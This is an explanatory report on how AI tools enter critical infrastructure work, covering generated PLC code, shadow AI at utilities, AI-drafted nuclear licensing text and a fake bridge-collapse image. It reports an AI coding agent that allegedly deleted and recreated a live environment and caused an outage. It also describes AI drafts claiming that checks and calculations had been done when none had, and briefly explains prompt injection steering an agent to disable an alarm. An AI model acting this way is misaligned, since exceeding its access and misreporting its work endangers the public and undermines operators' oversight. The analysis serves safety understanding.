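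Models can also write the properties, with the same risk that the program and the properties share a mistake. In one of Kim and colleagues' cases, an AI system produced a program that satisfied all the properties it had generated. Both required the receiving station to confirm that it had a part before the gripper let go, but the station could confirm this only after the gripper let go, so the machine stood still. Yang and colleagues found that GPT-4o struggled to write valid formal models and properties, and concluded that people still had to be involved.

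A verification tool can also pass a program without checking its logic. According to *ESBMC-GraphPLC* (2026), an earlier tool accepted ladder programs saved in graphical form but translated them into empty programs, which could not violate any property. All the programming environments tested for that paper save ladder logic in this form.

**Commissioning tests** run on the real equipment before the engineers hand it over. They catch errors a simulator can't, such as swapped sensor wires or a level sensor with the wrong scale. But time is short, and equipment can be hard to put into unusual states. The team may fill the tank once and watch the pump stop at 90%, but not test what happens as the level falls, because waiting for the town to draw it down would take an hour. They are even less likely to cut the power during a trip to check whether the program retains the trip. A routine that a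 contractor adds two years later may get only a brief check.

**Independent safety systems** come last. Suppose the tank has a hard-wired float switch at 95%. If the program never stopped the pump, the switch would. But the one-line program stops the pump at 90% and restarts it just below that, so the level never reaches 95% and the switch never acts. The motor may start dozens of times an hour until it overheats. A high-level switch also can't help if the pump wrongly stays off and the town runs out of water.

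Each of these checks can catch errors that another misses, and together they should stop most errors of the kind the experiments found. They provide less protection when one chatbot has supplied the program, its tests and the properties to be verified, because the same misreading can then appear in all three. Mistakes shared across many sites are a separate problem.

### Does a coding assistant count as a safety tool?

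Where a program carries out a safety function, engineers usually work to a functional-safety standard, and the most general one is IEC 61508. It covers the tools that people use to write the software as well as the software itself. UL (2024), a testing and certification company, explains that clause 7.4.4 of the standard's third part sorts these tools into three classes according to the harm a fault in the tool could do:

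| Class | What the tool does | Typical example |
|---|---|---|
| T1 | Produces nothing that can end up in the running program | A text editor |
| T2 | Tests or checks the program, so a fault can hide an error but not create one | A tool that measures test coverage |
| T3 | Produces output that contributes, directly or indirectly, to the running program | A compiler |

The classes date from 2010, long before coding assistants, but their definitions are broad enough to cover them. A chatbot fits T3 if it writes part of the code for a pressure cutoff, and T2 if the engineer only asks it for test cases. Even if she reads every line and types it in herself, the word "indirectly" in the T3 definition makes it hard to argue that the chatbot is closer to a textbook than a compiler.

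T3 tools are allowed, but somebody has to justify relying on them. UL lists several accepted ways to do so, including testing the tool against its specification, a long record of successful use, and development under a safety standard. A compiler can meet these demands because it stays the same until its maker releases a new version. A chatbot may answer the same question differently tomorrow, and its provider can replace the model behind it, so a record of past use is much less valuable. Treating the chatbot's code as an unverified draft and relying fully on testing the finished program is more realistic than trying to justify the chatbot as a tool.

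According to *Application Development and Testing*, part of a safety manual from the safety controller manufacturer Rockwell Automation, the company's own programming software is certified under clause 7.4.4 and needs no further justification, but customers must justify any other tool they use. A contractor who pastes a chatbot's routine into the certified software has therefore used a second tool that the certificate doesn't cover. If she doesn't mention the chatbot, the assessor has no reason to ask for a justification.

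The rules are also limited to safety functions. A routine that alternates two pumps would normally fall outside IEC 61508, however much a town depends on it. The IEC is preparing a new edition and circulated draft definitions for comment in the first half of 2025 (IEC, 2025).

### When the AI makes the change itself

So far a person has always copied the code into the controller. AI agents, which can carry out a series of actions themselves, may take over part of that work. *From Code Generator to Engineering Companion* (2026) describes an assistant for a small plant that sorts coloured discs. It has four levels of access: giving advice, writing code, compiling it and loading it into the PLC. The engineer has to start the last two steps. In the sample conversation, though, she goes straight from a successful compilation to loading the program, without simulating it first.

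The best-known dispute over a change made by an AI agent comes from cloud computing. In early 2026, the Financial Times reported that an Amazon Web Services outage in December 2025 had followed a change by Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool. Four people familiar with the matter said that engineers had let Kiro make certain changes and that it decided to "delete and recreate the environment", according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*. The outage lasted 13 hours and mainly affected China. According to GeekWire, the newspaper attributed at least two outages to AI coding tools.

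Amazon rejected this account. It blamed user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and wrote that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual change. Amazon said the event affected only Cost Explorer, a service that shows customers their spending, in one of 39 regions, and that no customer contacted the company about it.

Both accounts can be partly right. When an agent with too much access deletes something important, its decision and the excess access both contribute to the damage. A person with the same access could have done the same damage, as Amazon says, but would probably have paused before deleting a live system. An AI agent might not, so tight access controls matter more when one is used.

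In March 2026 a series of failures on Amazon's shopping site led to a similar dispute. Nolan reports that internal documents seen by CNBC and the Financial Times originally listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a "trend of incidents". According to CNBC, someone deleted the reference before a meeting about the incidents. Amazon replied that only one of the incidents involved AI tools, and that its cause was unrelated to AI. The company said its systems had let an engineering team's mistake spread further than it should have.

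## What happens when infrastructure staff consult general chatbots?

Most people at a water company or power utility never touch control code. They write reports, answer emails, fill in work orders and look up rules, and a general chatbot such as ChatGPT can help with all of that. The fullest account of how they use chatbots is an interview study by Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues at CSIRO, the Australian science agency. It covered 27 organisations, with ten in water and sewerage, ten in energy and seven in communications. Three had 100 employees or fewer, and two had more than 5,000.

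All but one organisation reported shadow AI. One interviewee guessed that it involved "close to 80 or 90% of people", and another said that anyone who denied having it was "probably dreaming". The remaining organisation had blocked unapproved tools soon after ChatGPT became popular, but such a block covers only the employer's network and computers, not employees' own phones. This organisation may have had less shadow AI than the others, or it may only have detected less.

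### What staff used it for, and why

Staff mainly used chatbots to draft, edit and summarise documents, including reports, emails, regulatory text and slides. They also asked about regulations, market conditions and technical background, and sometimes uploaded a spreadsheet for a quick summary. One interviewee described a ten-page research report made with Gemini, Google's chatbot. Another admitted to preparing a technical report with shadow AI, and colleagues who rely on such a report may not know that AI drafted it.

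Some staff used general chatbots to draft training materials, which may give AI more influence over how equipment is operated than "drafting" suggests. If a chatbot lists two valves in the wrong order in a training handout, a new operator may learn that order and follow it months later.

Interviewees mentioned coding less often and described it as occasional and exploratory. At a few organisations, staff had built their own retrieval systems, which search a collection of documents and pass the relevant passages to a language model. ChatGPT was the most common tool overall, and staff also used Claude for code and Gemini for research.

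Staff used unapproved chatbots because they saved time, cost little or nothing and were already on their phones. Some also took their managers' enthusiasm for AI as permission. Approved tools could be slow to arrive. One organisation had databases from the 1980s, and several worked to budget or regulatory cycles of four or five years. When an approved tool did arrive, usually Microsoft Copilot, some people kept using their old chatbot out of habit or because it did more.

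### What employers did about it

A few organisations banned public chatbots outright, some only after supplying an alternative. The Chinese chatbot DeepSeek was the only one they all blocked, following government advice. Most preferred to monitor use and talk to the people involved. Some switched off risky features, granted exceptions to staff who accepted the risk, or displayed a warning when an employee opened a chatbot. Nearly all relied on training, though it dealt mainly with sensitive data and rarely with shadow AI.

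Interviewees defended this leniency by arguing that a ban would push staff onto personal devices, where nobody could see what they were doing. That is plausible, but the interviews don't show whether it is true. The one organisation that reported no shadow AI had blocked it early, and the ban may have either stopped the use or hidden it.

A more basic limitation is that most of these measures check only what employees send to a chatbot, not its replies. For example, monitoring software that flags an outgoing engineering drawing cannot detect that the reply recommended the wrong pressure setting.

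Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues used the interviews to derive a threat model with three pathways. In "boundary bypass", an employee uses a public AI service, and the organisation can no longer track its data or, often, what the data is being used for. In "capability expansion", an approved product gains an AI feature, or staff use an approved AI tool for something nobody assessed. One interviewee gave the example of an AI analysis that revealed a colleague's pay to an employee who had permission to open all the underlying files. In "governance circumvention", people with technical skills or administrator rights install models or connect them to internal data without review.

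Administrators probably deserve the most attention at a small utility, where the same person may look after both the office computers and the SCADA server. But the threat model is about losing track of data and decisions, and it doesn't describe how a pump would fail.

### What the interviews did not find

The study found no major incident, no safety-critical use and no unsanctioned AI agents. Several interviewees explicitly ruled out agents, and one described what staff were doing as "very casual shadow AI". Another said the most sensitive systems were well protected and only a few well-trained people ran them.

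These negative findings deserve as much weight as the finding that shadow AI is widespread, but some are stronger than others. Senior staff would normally hear about a major incident. If a town's water tank had emptied because someone followed a chatbot's advice, executives would know that the tank had emptied, and the investigation would have had a fair chance of discovering that a chatbot was involved.

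The interviewees are much less likely to know what an operator does on a night shift. Of the 32, 18 were executives or senior managers and another seven led digital, data or AI teams. The listed job roles include no control-room operators or maintenance technicians. The researchers chose senior people deliberately because they were studying how organisations govern AI. An operator who looks up a fault code on her own phone leaves no trace on the company's network, and she has little reason to tell her manager.

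At one organisation, managers learned of the home-made retrieval systems only when the people who built them wanted to share them with colleagues. An engineer who ran an agent without sharing it could have gone unnoticed.

### From a wrong answer to a pump setting

A chatbot's wrong answer could reach equipment at the hill town's water works. Suppose the low-pressure cutoff, set at 10 pounds per square inch (psi), has stopped the booster pump three nights in a row. The operator suspects a faulty sensor and asks a chatbot how to stop false trips. The sensor is fine, but a new bottling plant is drawing on the same main at night.

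| Step | What happens | What could stop the error |
|---|---|---|
| Question | The operator asks how to prevent false low-pressure trips | The site's fault procedure, or a call to the engineer on duty |
| Missing plant context | She doesn't mention the bottling plant, because nobody has told her about it | A register of protective settings that gives the reason for each one |
| Plausible reply | The chatbot blames electrical noise and suggests a 5 psi cutoff with a 20-second delay | A reading from a separate gauge on the main |
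| Work order | She asks a technician to make the change | A second person who has to approve changes to protective settings |
| Action | The pump keeps running while the pressure falls | A hard-wired pressure switch, or a low-pressure alarm that someone answers |

The chatbot's advice would be reasonable at a different plant, since electrical noise does cause false trips and a short delay is a common remedy. The chatbot could have asked what else draws on the main, but the operator wouldn't have known the answer.

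For weeks after the change, nothing goes wrong. Then a fire crew opens a hydrant in the valley, the pressure drops quickly, and the pump keeps drawing water for another 20 seconds. That may be long enough to pull dirty groundwater into the main.

In *AI and Operational Boundaries*, Bye (2026) distinguishes AI that helps operators control a plant in real time from AI that engineers use off-line, for instance in maintenance. Bye, who works on the Halden research project on nuclear safety, expects people to find off-line mistakes more easily because they have time to think. But maintenance can also introduce latent failures, which stay hidden until the plant needs the equipment. The lowered cutoff is one of these. The technician had all day to question it, but he saw a routine work order from a trusted colleague, with no mention of a chatbot.

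Checking the separate gauge or calling the engineer helps only if the operator doubts the chatbot's answer enough to do so. A hard-wired switch works whether or not the operator has doubts, but if the cutoff is only a setting in the PLC, the alarm is almost the only other safeguard.

The Australian interviewees reported no case like this. Formal rules also keep general chatbots out of some control rooms, though an operator can still read ChatGPT's answer on her phone. Kroposki says in *Generative AI for Grid Operations* that the mandatory cybersecurity rules for the US power grid currently allow no cloud services, so his national laboratory is developing a grid chatbot that runs on the utility's own computers.

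### Do people notice when the advice is wrong?

No published experiment seems to have tested whether working control-room operators catch wrong advice from a general chatbot. In July 2026, Bye still listed as an open question whether operators would trust a language model "even when it fails". *Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents*, published in September 2026, relies heavily on the assumption that a well-written but wrong explanation misleads the operator who reads it. The paper acknowledges that it did not test this assumption, and suggests that testing it with even ten participants would be a useful start.

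The gap exists partly because few control rooms have had such tools to study. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) describes AI decision support in grid operators' control rooms as still at an early stage. It lists GridOptions, which offers operators several plans for relieving overloaded lines, as one of the first such tools in use.

The closest experiments used a simulated formaldehyde plant. In *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024), 47 chemical engineering students dealt with equipment faults and alarms, and about half of them had an AI system that recommended actions. The students with AI reacted faster and followed the operating procedure more accurately, but the consequences for the plant were nearly the same in both groups. Eye tracking showed that during a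 critical alarm they looked more at the AI's suggestion than at the procedure. By the study's measures, they also understood the plant's condition less well than the other group, although the paper's abstract reports the opposite. The researchers warn of over-reliance, but they treated the AI's suggestions as the best possible ones, so the study didn't test whether students would catch a bad one.

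Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *Managing the unexpected*, tested 92 people, most of them master's students, on the same kind of simulator. They compared four levels of support, from a basic alarm screen to one with filtered alarms, on-screen procedures and AI advice. All three test scenarios began with an equipment failure, such as a faulty nitrogen valve, rather than with faulty advice.

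*Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (Figliè, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 134 practising industrial decision-makers answered questions about factory data, using either a chatbot or a dashboard of charts. The chatbot made easy tasks faster and less tiring, but this advantage shrank as the tasks became harder, and neither tool was consistently more accurate. Participants did not prefer the chatbot as the sole basis for later decisions, which suggests some healthy caution, although stated caution is weak evidence of what people do when an answer is wrong.

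The evidence on this question comes mostly from other fields, particularly medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

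*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) gives a much lower figure. Pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in a sample, then saw an AI's estimate and could revise their own. In 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%, they changed a correct judgement to a wrong one. In 29 others, they corrected a mistake after seeing the AI's estimate. Time pressure did not make the harmful changes more frequent, but the errors were larger.

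The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the 560 assessments include many in which the AI was right. The pathologists had also committed to an answer before they saw the AI's, whereas an operator who asks a chatbot about an unfamiliar fault code usually has no answer of her own. She may be more like the inexperienced radiologists, even if she has experience with pumps.

People can also distrust good advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), the AI was wrong in a quarter of the trials. Participants overrode about 39% of the wrong advice (9.7% of all trials), but also 28% of the correct advice (20.8% of all trials). They responded appropriately in 64% of trials, and would have reached 75% by accepting everything.

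Adding explanations and splitting the advice by type of data raised the share of appropriate responses from 62% to 67%, but only because participants followed the AI more often. They were no better at telling good advice from bad. This suggests that a chatbot's detailed reasoning may not help an operator spot its mistakes. *Transparent systems, opaque results* reports a similar pattern in research on diagnostic automation, where people rely on highly reliable systems less than they should.

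Whether staff check a chatbot's answer may depend as much on the effort involved as on their trust in AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI. They were less likely to correct a wrong label when correcting it took extra work, or when they already thought well of AI. Staff at the water works may likewise be less likely to check a chatbot's answer if they have to walk out to the gauge on a wet night.

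None of this proves that operators would do as badly. They know their plant, and many of them can watch what happens after a change and reverse it, which a radiologist can't do with a diagnosis. The risk a chatbot adds also depends on what they would have done without it. *The Hidden Risks of Engineering Without Proper Checking*, a Process Industry Informer column by someone who often examines failed designs, treats chatbots as part of an older problem, in which engineers have also taken advice and spreadsheets from strangers on social media without checking them.

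A direct test would not be difficult. Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) reports researchers' advice to evaluate people and AI together, with the AI performing well, moderately and poorly. A study of twenty working operators using a sometimes-wrong chatbot in a control-room simulator would be more informative than all the studies of students so far.

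### How drawings and configurations leak

A chatbot can create a risk without giving any advice. Suppose an engineer at a water utility uploads a network diagram and asks for a summary. The diagram lists the model and address of each PLC and shows the remote connection that a contractor uses. The file goes to the chatbot's provider and stays in the engineer's chat history. If she used a personal account, her employer can't delete the file, and she still has it after she changes jobs.

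If an employee has described her plant to a chatbot, anyone who guesses her password or breaks into the provider's systems could learn how the plant is laid out. An attacker would still need a way into the plant's own systems to operate any equipment, but would need less time to find one and would know what to look for once inside.

Employers can limit this by keeping sensitive drawings in a system that few people can open, or by offering an approved chatbot under a contract that restricts what the provider does with the data. They can also use data loss prevention software, which scans outgoing files and flags or blocks those with certain markings or patterns. One interviewee in the Australian study said the software worked only "to some extent", and others pointed out that an employee can always photograph the screen.

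Staff at several of the Australian organisations had shared engineering drawings, spreadsheets, regulatory submissions and internal surveys with public chatbots. One organisation found "a huge volume of documents" in its logs, and another had a privacy breach because someone shared code that contained personal information. The more than 1,300 alerts that one organisation recorded in a month are harder to interpret, because an alert only means that a file or message matched a rule, and the study doesn't separate harmless matches from real leaks. Interviewees attributed the incidents to ignorance rather than malice.

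They also tended to play them down, often because no customer data was involved. Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues object that this is the wrong test for critical infrastructure. The network diagram, for example, contains no customer's name, so disclosing it might not count as a privacy breach, yet it would be far more useful to a saboteur than a list of customers' water bills.

### An exception at the US cybersecurity agency

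In the summer of 2025, Madhu Gottumukkala, then acting director of CISA, uploaded agency documents to the public version of ChatGPT. Politico first reported this in January 2026. According to ITPro's *CISA's interim chief uploaded sensitive documents to a public version of ChatGPT*, the files included contracting documents marked "for official use only", but none were classified.

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), CISA's parent department, blocked ChatGPT for other employees at the time. Bloomberg Law's *Cyber Chief's ChatGPT Use Reveals 'Shadow AI' Risks* (2026) reports CISA's statement that Gottumukkala had used it under a temporary exception. A spokeswoman added that the use was "short-term and limited", with the department's controls in place. TechRepublic's *Trump's Acting Cyber Chief Allegedly Leaked Data to ChatGPT* reports that the uploads set off security alerts, and that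 four officials told Politico about a department-level review into whether the uploads had exposed government information.

Two news outlets called this shadow AI, but strictly it was not, because someone had approved it. The approval covered who could open the chatbot. Evidently neither it nor the alerts kept the wrong documents from being entered, and a review took place only afterwards.

Senate Judiciary Committee Chairman Grassley (2026) asked in a letter why the acting director had needed the exception, how his actual use compared with its intended scope, and whether anyone had given him guidance or contacted OpenAI about removing the files. A written exception that stated its purpose, the permitted data and an end date would have settled most of these questions in advance.

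ITPro reports no serious consequences, and the documents concerned contracting rather than plant design. But the Australian organisations that grant exceptions could have the same difficulty. Once an employee has signed to accept the risk, the organisation has a record that it gave permission, but it may have no record of how the employee uses the chatbot.

### When the tool can act for itself

With an ordinary chatbot, the operator reads the answer, decides whether to believe it and types in the number herself, and she can change her mind at any point. An AI agent on an engineer's laptop can open files, run commands and operate other programs, so it can remove some or all of those chances to reconsider.

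The agent normally runs under the engineer's own account. A computer checks the account's permissions, not whether a person or a program made the request. If the engineer can open the plant's drawings, so can the agent. If her laptop can connect to the PLC and her password is saved, the agent may be able to load a new program onto it. The agent gets her access without the training and experience that led her employer to grant it.

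An agent removes steps from both of the earlier paths. The engineer no longer has to choose a drawing and upload it, because an agent searching for an answer may read a whole folder and send parts of it to the provider. A wrong answer may also take effect without a work order. The agent might conclude that the pressure cutoff is too sensitive and change the setting itself, particularly if the engineer asked it to "fix the false trips" and approved its requests without checking them.

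An agent can also take instructions from someone other than its user. In an attack known as prompt injection, an attacker hides commands in material the agent reads, such as a supplier's manual or an email. The agent may follow them, whereas a person who found a strange instruction to disable an alarm in the middle of a manual would probably ignore it.

The plant's logs would show the engineer's name in every case. Investigators might find the agent's own record on her laptop, if the agent kept one and she had not deleted it. An ordinary chatbot leaves a smaller gap in the logs, because the person named there is the one who made the change.

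Designers of official systems deliberately make them pause for human approval. Kroposki's slides show a planned assistant for grid operators that examines alarms, runs simulations and proposes steps such as changing power stations' output, each time waiting for the operator to answer yes or no. An engineer who installs a general agent on her own decides how often it needs her approval, and she may soon tire of reviewing its requests.

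Some of the Australian employers had switched off agent features in tools they otherwise allowed, so staff already had access to tools that included these features at the time of the interviews. The interviews ended in April 2026 and can't show whether anyone has started using the features since. Bye's paper from July discusses agents as something designers could build to support operators, not as something staff already run. It isn't known how many engineers at utilities now have an agent on their laptops, and asking their managers may not give a reliable answer.

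## How does AI-generated analysis enter decisions about infrastructure?

A board member who reads a consultant's report usually can't tell whether a person or a model wrote it, whereas an operator who asks a chatbot about a fault code knows where the answer came from. The radiologists and pathologists who followed wrong AI advice at least knew its source, so they had a reason to doubt it.

Readers should check calculations whoever wrote them, but they can't check everything, so they rely on signs that someone did the work. When an engineer writes that she has recalculated the loads on a pipe, she almost always has. A language model can produce the same sentence without having recalculated anything, because similar reports contain it.

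### How a document loses its history

Suppose a bottling company wants to connect to a valley water main that feeds a hill town's booster pump. The water utility asks a contractor whether the main can carry the extra demand, and the contractor gives part of the job to a smaller firm. A junior engineer there asks an AI tool to draft the analysis.

At this point there is a nearly complete record of the draft's provenance, meaning where it came from and how it was made. Her account holds the prompt and the reply, and the draft may cite a page for each figure. The draft also includes the claim that night-time pressures "have been checked" and stay above 10 psi, though nobody has checked them.

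She corrects some street names, rewrites the introduction and deletes the citations because the contractor's template has no room for them. Her sentences and the model's now look the same. The contractor's senior engineer merges her text into a 60-page submission, exports it as a PDF without the editing history, and signs it. He may not know that she used AI. The waterworks manager then condenses the submission to one page for the board. The board reads that the contractor "has confirmed" the main's capacity, and it approves the connection.

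Nobody in this invented example hid anything, and the same office habits would remove a human author's working notes. But each hand-off added the name of someone responsible and removed a source, so the claim ends up looking better supported than it did at the start.

### Five ways to get a nuclear document wrong

Nuclear licensing provides unusually good evidence about AI-written engineering documents, because researchers have published both the drafts and the mistakes. The operator of a US nuclear plant must apply to the NRC, the nuclear regulator, to produce more power than the plant's licence allows. Recent applications typically exceed 100 pages. Applicants collect facts from the plant's technical specifications, which set its operating conditions, and from its safety analysis report.

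Mapes, Giraud and colleagues (2025), in *AI for Interpreting Nuclear Power Plant Documents for Power Uprates*, tested whether AI could find such facts. They work at Idaho National Laboratory, a US government research centre. They gave a retrieval system 6,662 pages about the Farley plant in Alabama, then tried to reproduce one sentence from its real application. That sentence says that a water spray keeps the pressure in the containment, the sealed structure around the reactor, below its design pressure of 54 psi in certain accidents. The system worked on a simple test question, but the researchers also recorded five kinds of failure:

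| Failure | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieves the wrong document | What is the containment's design pressure? | 55 psi, from a generic document. Farley's own report gives 54 |
| Misinterprets the document | The same question, typed as keywords | 54 psi, but with a reference to a table that doesn't contain the figure |
| Relies on the model's own knowledge | Does the spray keep the pressure below the design limit? | A correct answer from the model's training, after the search had found only irrelevant text |
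| Invents a fact | Does the spray raise or lower the peak pressure? | Correctly "decrease", but with "MSLB" explained as a "minor stationary leak" when it means a main steam line break |
| Declines to answer | What does MSLB mean? | "I don't know", although the term was in the documents |

Three of the five replies got the main point right, so a hurried reader would probably have accepted them. The first is more worrying because it makes the containment seem slightly stronger than it is. The generic document prints 55 in square brackets, which probably mark a value that each plant should replace with its own. The reply left out the brackets, which were the only warning that the number might not apply to a given plant.

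These are single examples, so they don't give a failure rate. The model was Phi-3-small, a small model from 2024 that can run without sending sensitive data to the cloud. Today's models would probably answer most of these questions correctly.

The laboratory's longer report is more relevant to the board of the water works because it describes a test of drafting. In *The Use of Artificial Intelligence to Interpret Technical Specifications*, Mapes, Al Rashdan and colleagues (2025) gave a chatbot based on GPT-4o the sections on control rod machinery from other plants' applications and asked for a Farley version. An expert found the wording mostly acceptable. But the draft stated that updated earthquake and accident loads were within the allowed limits, although nobody had calculated those loads for Farley. Almost the same sentence appears in the application from the Byron and Braidwood plants,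 which supplied much of the text, but there it refers to a calculation done for those plants.

The draft also gave a coolant temperature of 554.2°F, when the correct figure for Farley was 541.1°F. The researchers then supplied pages from Farley's own documents, but the second draft again described reviews that hadn't taken place, and it named the 1974 edition of an engineering code where Farley's application relied on the 1968 edition.

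Stronger models looked up facts more accurately, but were still unreliable. In February 2025 the researchers asked five AI systems for the containment design pressures of 11 reactors. One system answered all 11 correctly, then gave wrong answers when the researchers reworded a question slightly and asked for the pressure "in psig".

### Keeping the sources attached

Another Idaho team tried to keep track of sources from the start. In *From Data to Evidence*, Mandelli, Wang and colleagues attached a record to every passage, table and figure in about 140 documents on a small research reactor at Idaho State University. Each record gave the document's name, the page and a digital fingerprint of the content. A language model then drafted a safety report from these passages, tables and figures. It had to cite at least one of them for every factual claim and insert a visible marker wherever evidence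 was missing. A separate check flagged sentences that didn't resemble any of the evidence.

The system drafted all 53 sections in about 90 minutes and left 201 gap markers. Mandelli and colleagues count these markers as a success, since a human author might have written past the same gaps without flagging them. The first draft also contained four critical factual errors. One section said the reactor's fuel was highly enriched uranium, when it is low-enriched. This happened because the search had again selected generic guidance over the reactor's own documents. The team fixed such errors by changing the search instructions.

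The system saves two versions of each draft, one with citations for auditors and one without them for easier reading. This is sensible as long as the two stay together. If a contractor forwards only the version without citations, the recipient is no better informed than the hill town's board.

A general disclosure of AI use is less useful than sentence-by-sentence citations. The longer Farley report acknowledges that its authors used generative AI to improve the wording, which is more than most consultants' reports disclose, but readers can't tell which sentences the AI changed.

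### Declared drafting, with human review

In March 2026 the US Department of Energy announced that an AI tool had converted a preliminary safety analysis for a generic gas-cooled reactor into the format of an NRC licence application. The announcement, *Department of Energy Unleashes AI to Reduce Reactor Licensing Timelines* (2026), reports that the tool produced 208 pages in one day, a job that normally takes a team four to six weeks. An expert then checked the result for accuracy, consistency and missing information.

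The announcement praises the draft's "quality, rigor, and depth". In Nuclear News' *The DOE's plan for AI in NRC licensing* (2026), the expert is less enthusiastic, saying the draft was what one would expect of a "Revision 0 document", meaning a first version. A department spokesperson also said the tool needed to get better at distinguishing safety limits from normal operating ranges. At the hill town's pump, for example, the intake pressure might normally vary between 30 and 45 psi, with a safety limit of 10. A report that gave 30 as the limit would lead to needless shutdowns, while one that gave 10 as the bottom of the normal range could make a dangerous pressure look routine.

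The department wants AI to write drafts and experts to refine and review them. It also plans a tool for recording and resolving discrepancies, and an AI "reviewing agent" that compares drafts with NRC guidance. Lacich's *AI For Permitting*, a slide deck for an NRC workshop, adds that Idaho's experts will ask the questions a regulator would ask and count the errors.

The applicant remains responsible for whatever it submits. An NRC rule from October 2026 lets companies support commercial applications with analyses from government demonstration reactors. According to *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026), these companies must identify any differences in design, site or hazards that could affect safety. The Farley drafts failed on this kind of difference between plants, so an applicant who uses AI for the comparison should check it especially closely.

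The regulator's staff use AI too. NRC's *Licensing Efficiencies* describes a trial of an internal AI tool in the review of a uranium enrichment plant, and an NRC official quoted in *Artificial intelligence is cutting months off nuclear licensing review times, official says* (Graham, 2026) credits AI with shortening reviews. According to NRC slides, one assistant is limited to routine tasks, such as checking that an application covers the required topics. *AI Application for Accelerating NRC Licensing Reviews* (Dave, 2026) proposes that AI agents handle many of the exchanges between applicant and regulator, on the grounds that 95% of them involve no blocking issue. But if similar models write and check an application, the checking model may miss the writing model's errors, such as a plausible sentence about a calculation nobody did.

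The AI Now Institute's *Ban the Use of AI in the Nuclear-Energy Permitting Process* argues that generative AI makes mistakes in licensing more likely. The Farley drafts support this claim for unreviewed text. But the Department of Energy proposes using reviewed text, and human first drafts also contain mistakes. To settle the dispute, someone would have to count the errors that remain in AI-drafted and human-drafted applications after the same expert review. Idaho's planned error counts would cover only the AI drafts.

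All these uses are on record, so they can't show how many consultants use AI without mentioning it. They do show that AI can produce a convincing safety document, and that the time saved gives people a strong reason to use it. Undeclared drafts probably contain the same kinds of error, though the error rates may differ. An undeclared draft might come from a newer and better model, but its reviewer has no reason to look for AI's typical mistakes, and a water board's consultant faces no review as rigorous as the NRC's. The Australian interviews suggest that undeclared drafting happens in infrastructure companies.

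IEEE Spectrum, quoted in Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026), reports that nearly all 94 US reactors had an offer to integrate AI into their operations this year and that most accepted. Operators made and recorded those decisions, but the nuclear industry's openness about AI doesn't prove that it uses more AI than other industries.

### The bridge at Lancaster

AI-generated material can also affect an operator that has neither used AI nor hired anyone who did. On the night of 3 December 2025, a magnitude 3.3 earthquake shook Lancashire in north-west England. A picture that seemed to show major damage to Carlisle Bridge, a railway bridge in Lancaster, then spread on social media.

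Network Rail, which runs Britain's railway infrastructure, learned of the picture of the damaged bridge at half past midnight, according to Misbar's *UK rail disruptions after AI generated image bridge collapse circulates* (2025). It stopped trains over the bridge for about an hour and a half while staff inspected it and found no damage. 1News' *Trains cancelled over AI-manipulated photo of damaged UK bridge* reports that 32 services were delayed, including passenger and freight trains. The late hour probably limited the number of passengers affected.

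The picture is suspected to be AI-generated, but two weeks later the law firm CMS, in *When a fake photo stops the trains* (2025), still described its precise origin as unverified. The origin made little difference to the railway that night, since a skilled forger with ordinary photo software could have caused the same stoppage. AI mainly lets more people make such a picture, and quickly enough to exploit an earthquake on the same night.

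Accounts differ on whether the picture fooled Network Rail. According to a summary in the OECD's *AI-Generated Fake Bridge Collapse Image Disrupts UK Rail Services* (2025), the company mistook it for real. But in a written answer to Parliament, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Railways* (2025), transport minister Lord Hendy said Network Rail had treated the picture like any other unconfirmed report, such as a phone call from a member of the public. In such cases staff slow or stop trains and send someone to look, while colleagues check the report against drivers' accounts, cameras and sensors on the structure.

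The minister had an interest in defending the railway, but his account fits the events. Network Rail only had to think the picture might be real to stop the trains. The OECD labels the summary on its page as AI-generated and asks readers not to present it as the organisation's official view. Anyone who copies the sentence without that label removes the record of where it came from, as happened in the bottling-plant report.

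The picture stopped trains, so this was more than exposure. The check also succeeded, as an existing procedure designed for phone calls, not AI, established the truth in 90 minutes with modest disruption.

### False alarms and false reassurance

The Lancaster incident was a false alarm, in which wrong information stopped a service that could safely have continued. Wrong information can also give false reassurance, which lets a hazard continue.

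Operators have good reason to tolerate false alarms. Suppose stopping the trains costs £20,000 and running them over a damaged bridge would cost £100 million. Stopping is worthwhile whenever the chance of damage exceeds 1 in 5,000 (£20,000 divided by £100 million). Even if 999 of every 1,000 pictures of a damaged bridge were fake, the railway should still stop for each one. Forgers can therefore keep imposing this cost, so it is worth paying for quicker checks. A camera aimed at the bridge might show within minutes whether it is damaged.

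A video might have caused another false alarm in Shanghai in June 2026, when a small amount of plaster fell in a metro station. Police said that a woman had used AI to make a video of a large ceiling collapse there (930老友记, 2026, *警方辟谣上海地铁顶部大面积坠落*). The report mentions no interruption to trains. If such videos become common, staff may get used to false alarms and start to dismiss pictures of real damage.

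A false alarm also tends to be corrected because someone goes to check, but false reassurance removes the reason to check. If a contractor submitted an AI-edited photograph of a repair that never happened, Network Rail would not start its procedure for suspicious reports, because a picture of a sound bridge gives it no reason to stop trains. The hazard could remain until someone found it in a routine inspection or the bridge failed.

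The Idaho studies and the accounts of Lancaster contain no real case in which AI-generated material persuaded an operator to leave a hazard in place. This is only weak evidence that none has occurred, because investigators might well find after an accident that a report was wrong without learning that a model had written it.

The nearest documented example is the Farley draft, which included an assurance that the updated loads were within limits. It was a laboratory exercise, and an expert who knew that AI had written the text caught the error. There was no load calculation, so a reviewer who didn't know could still have caught the error by asking for one.

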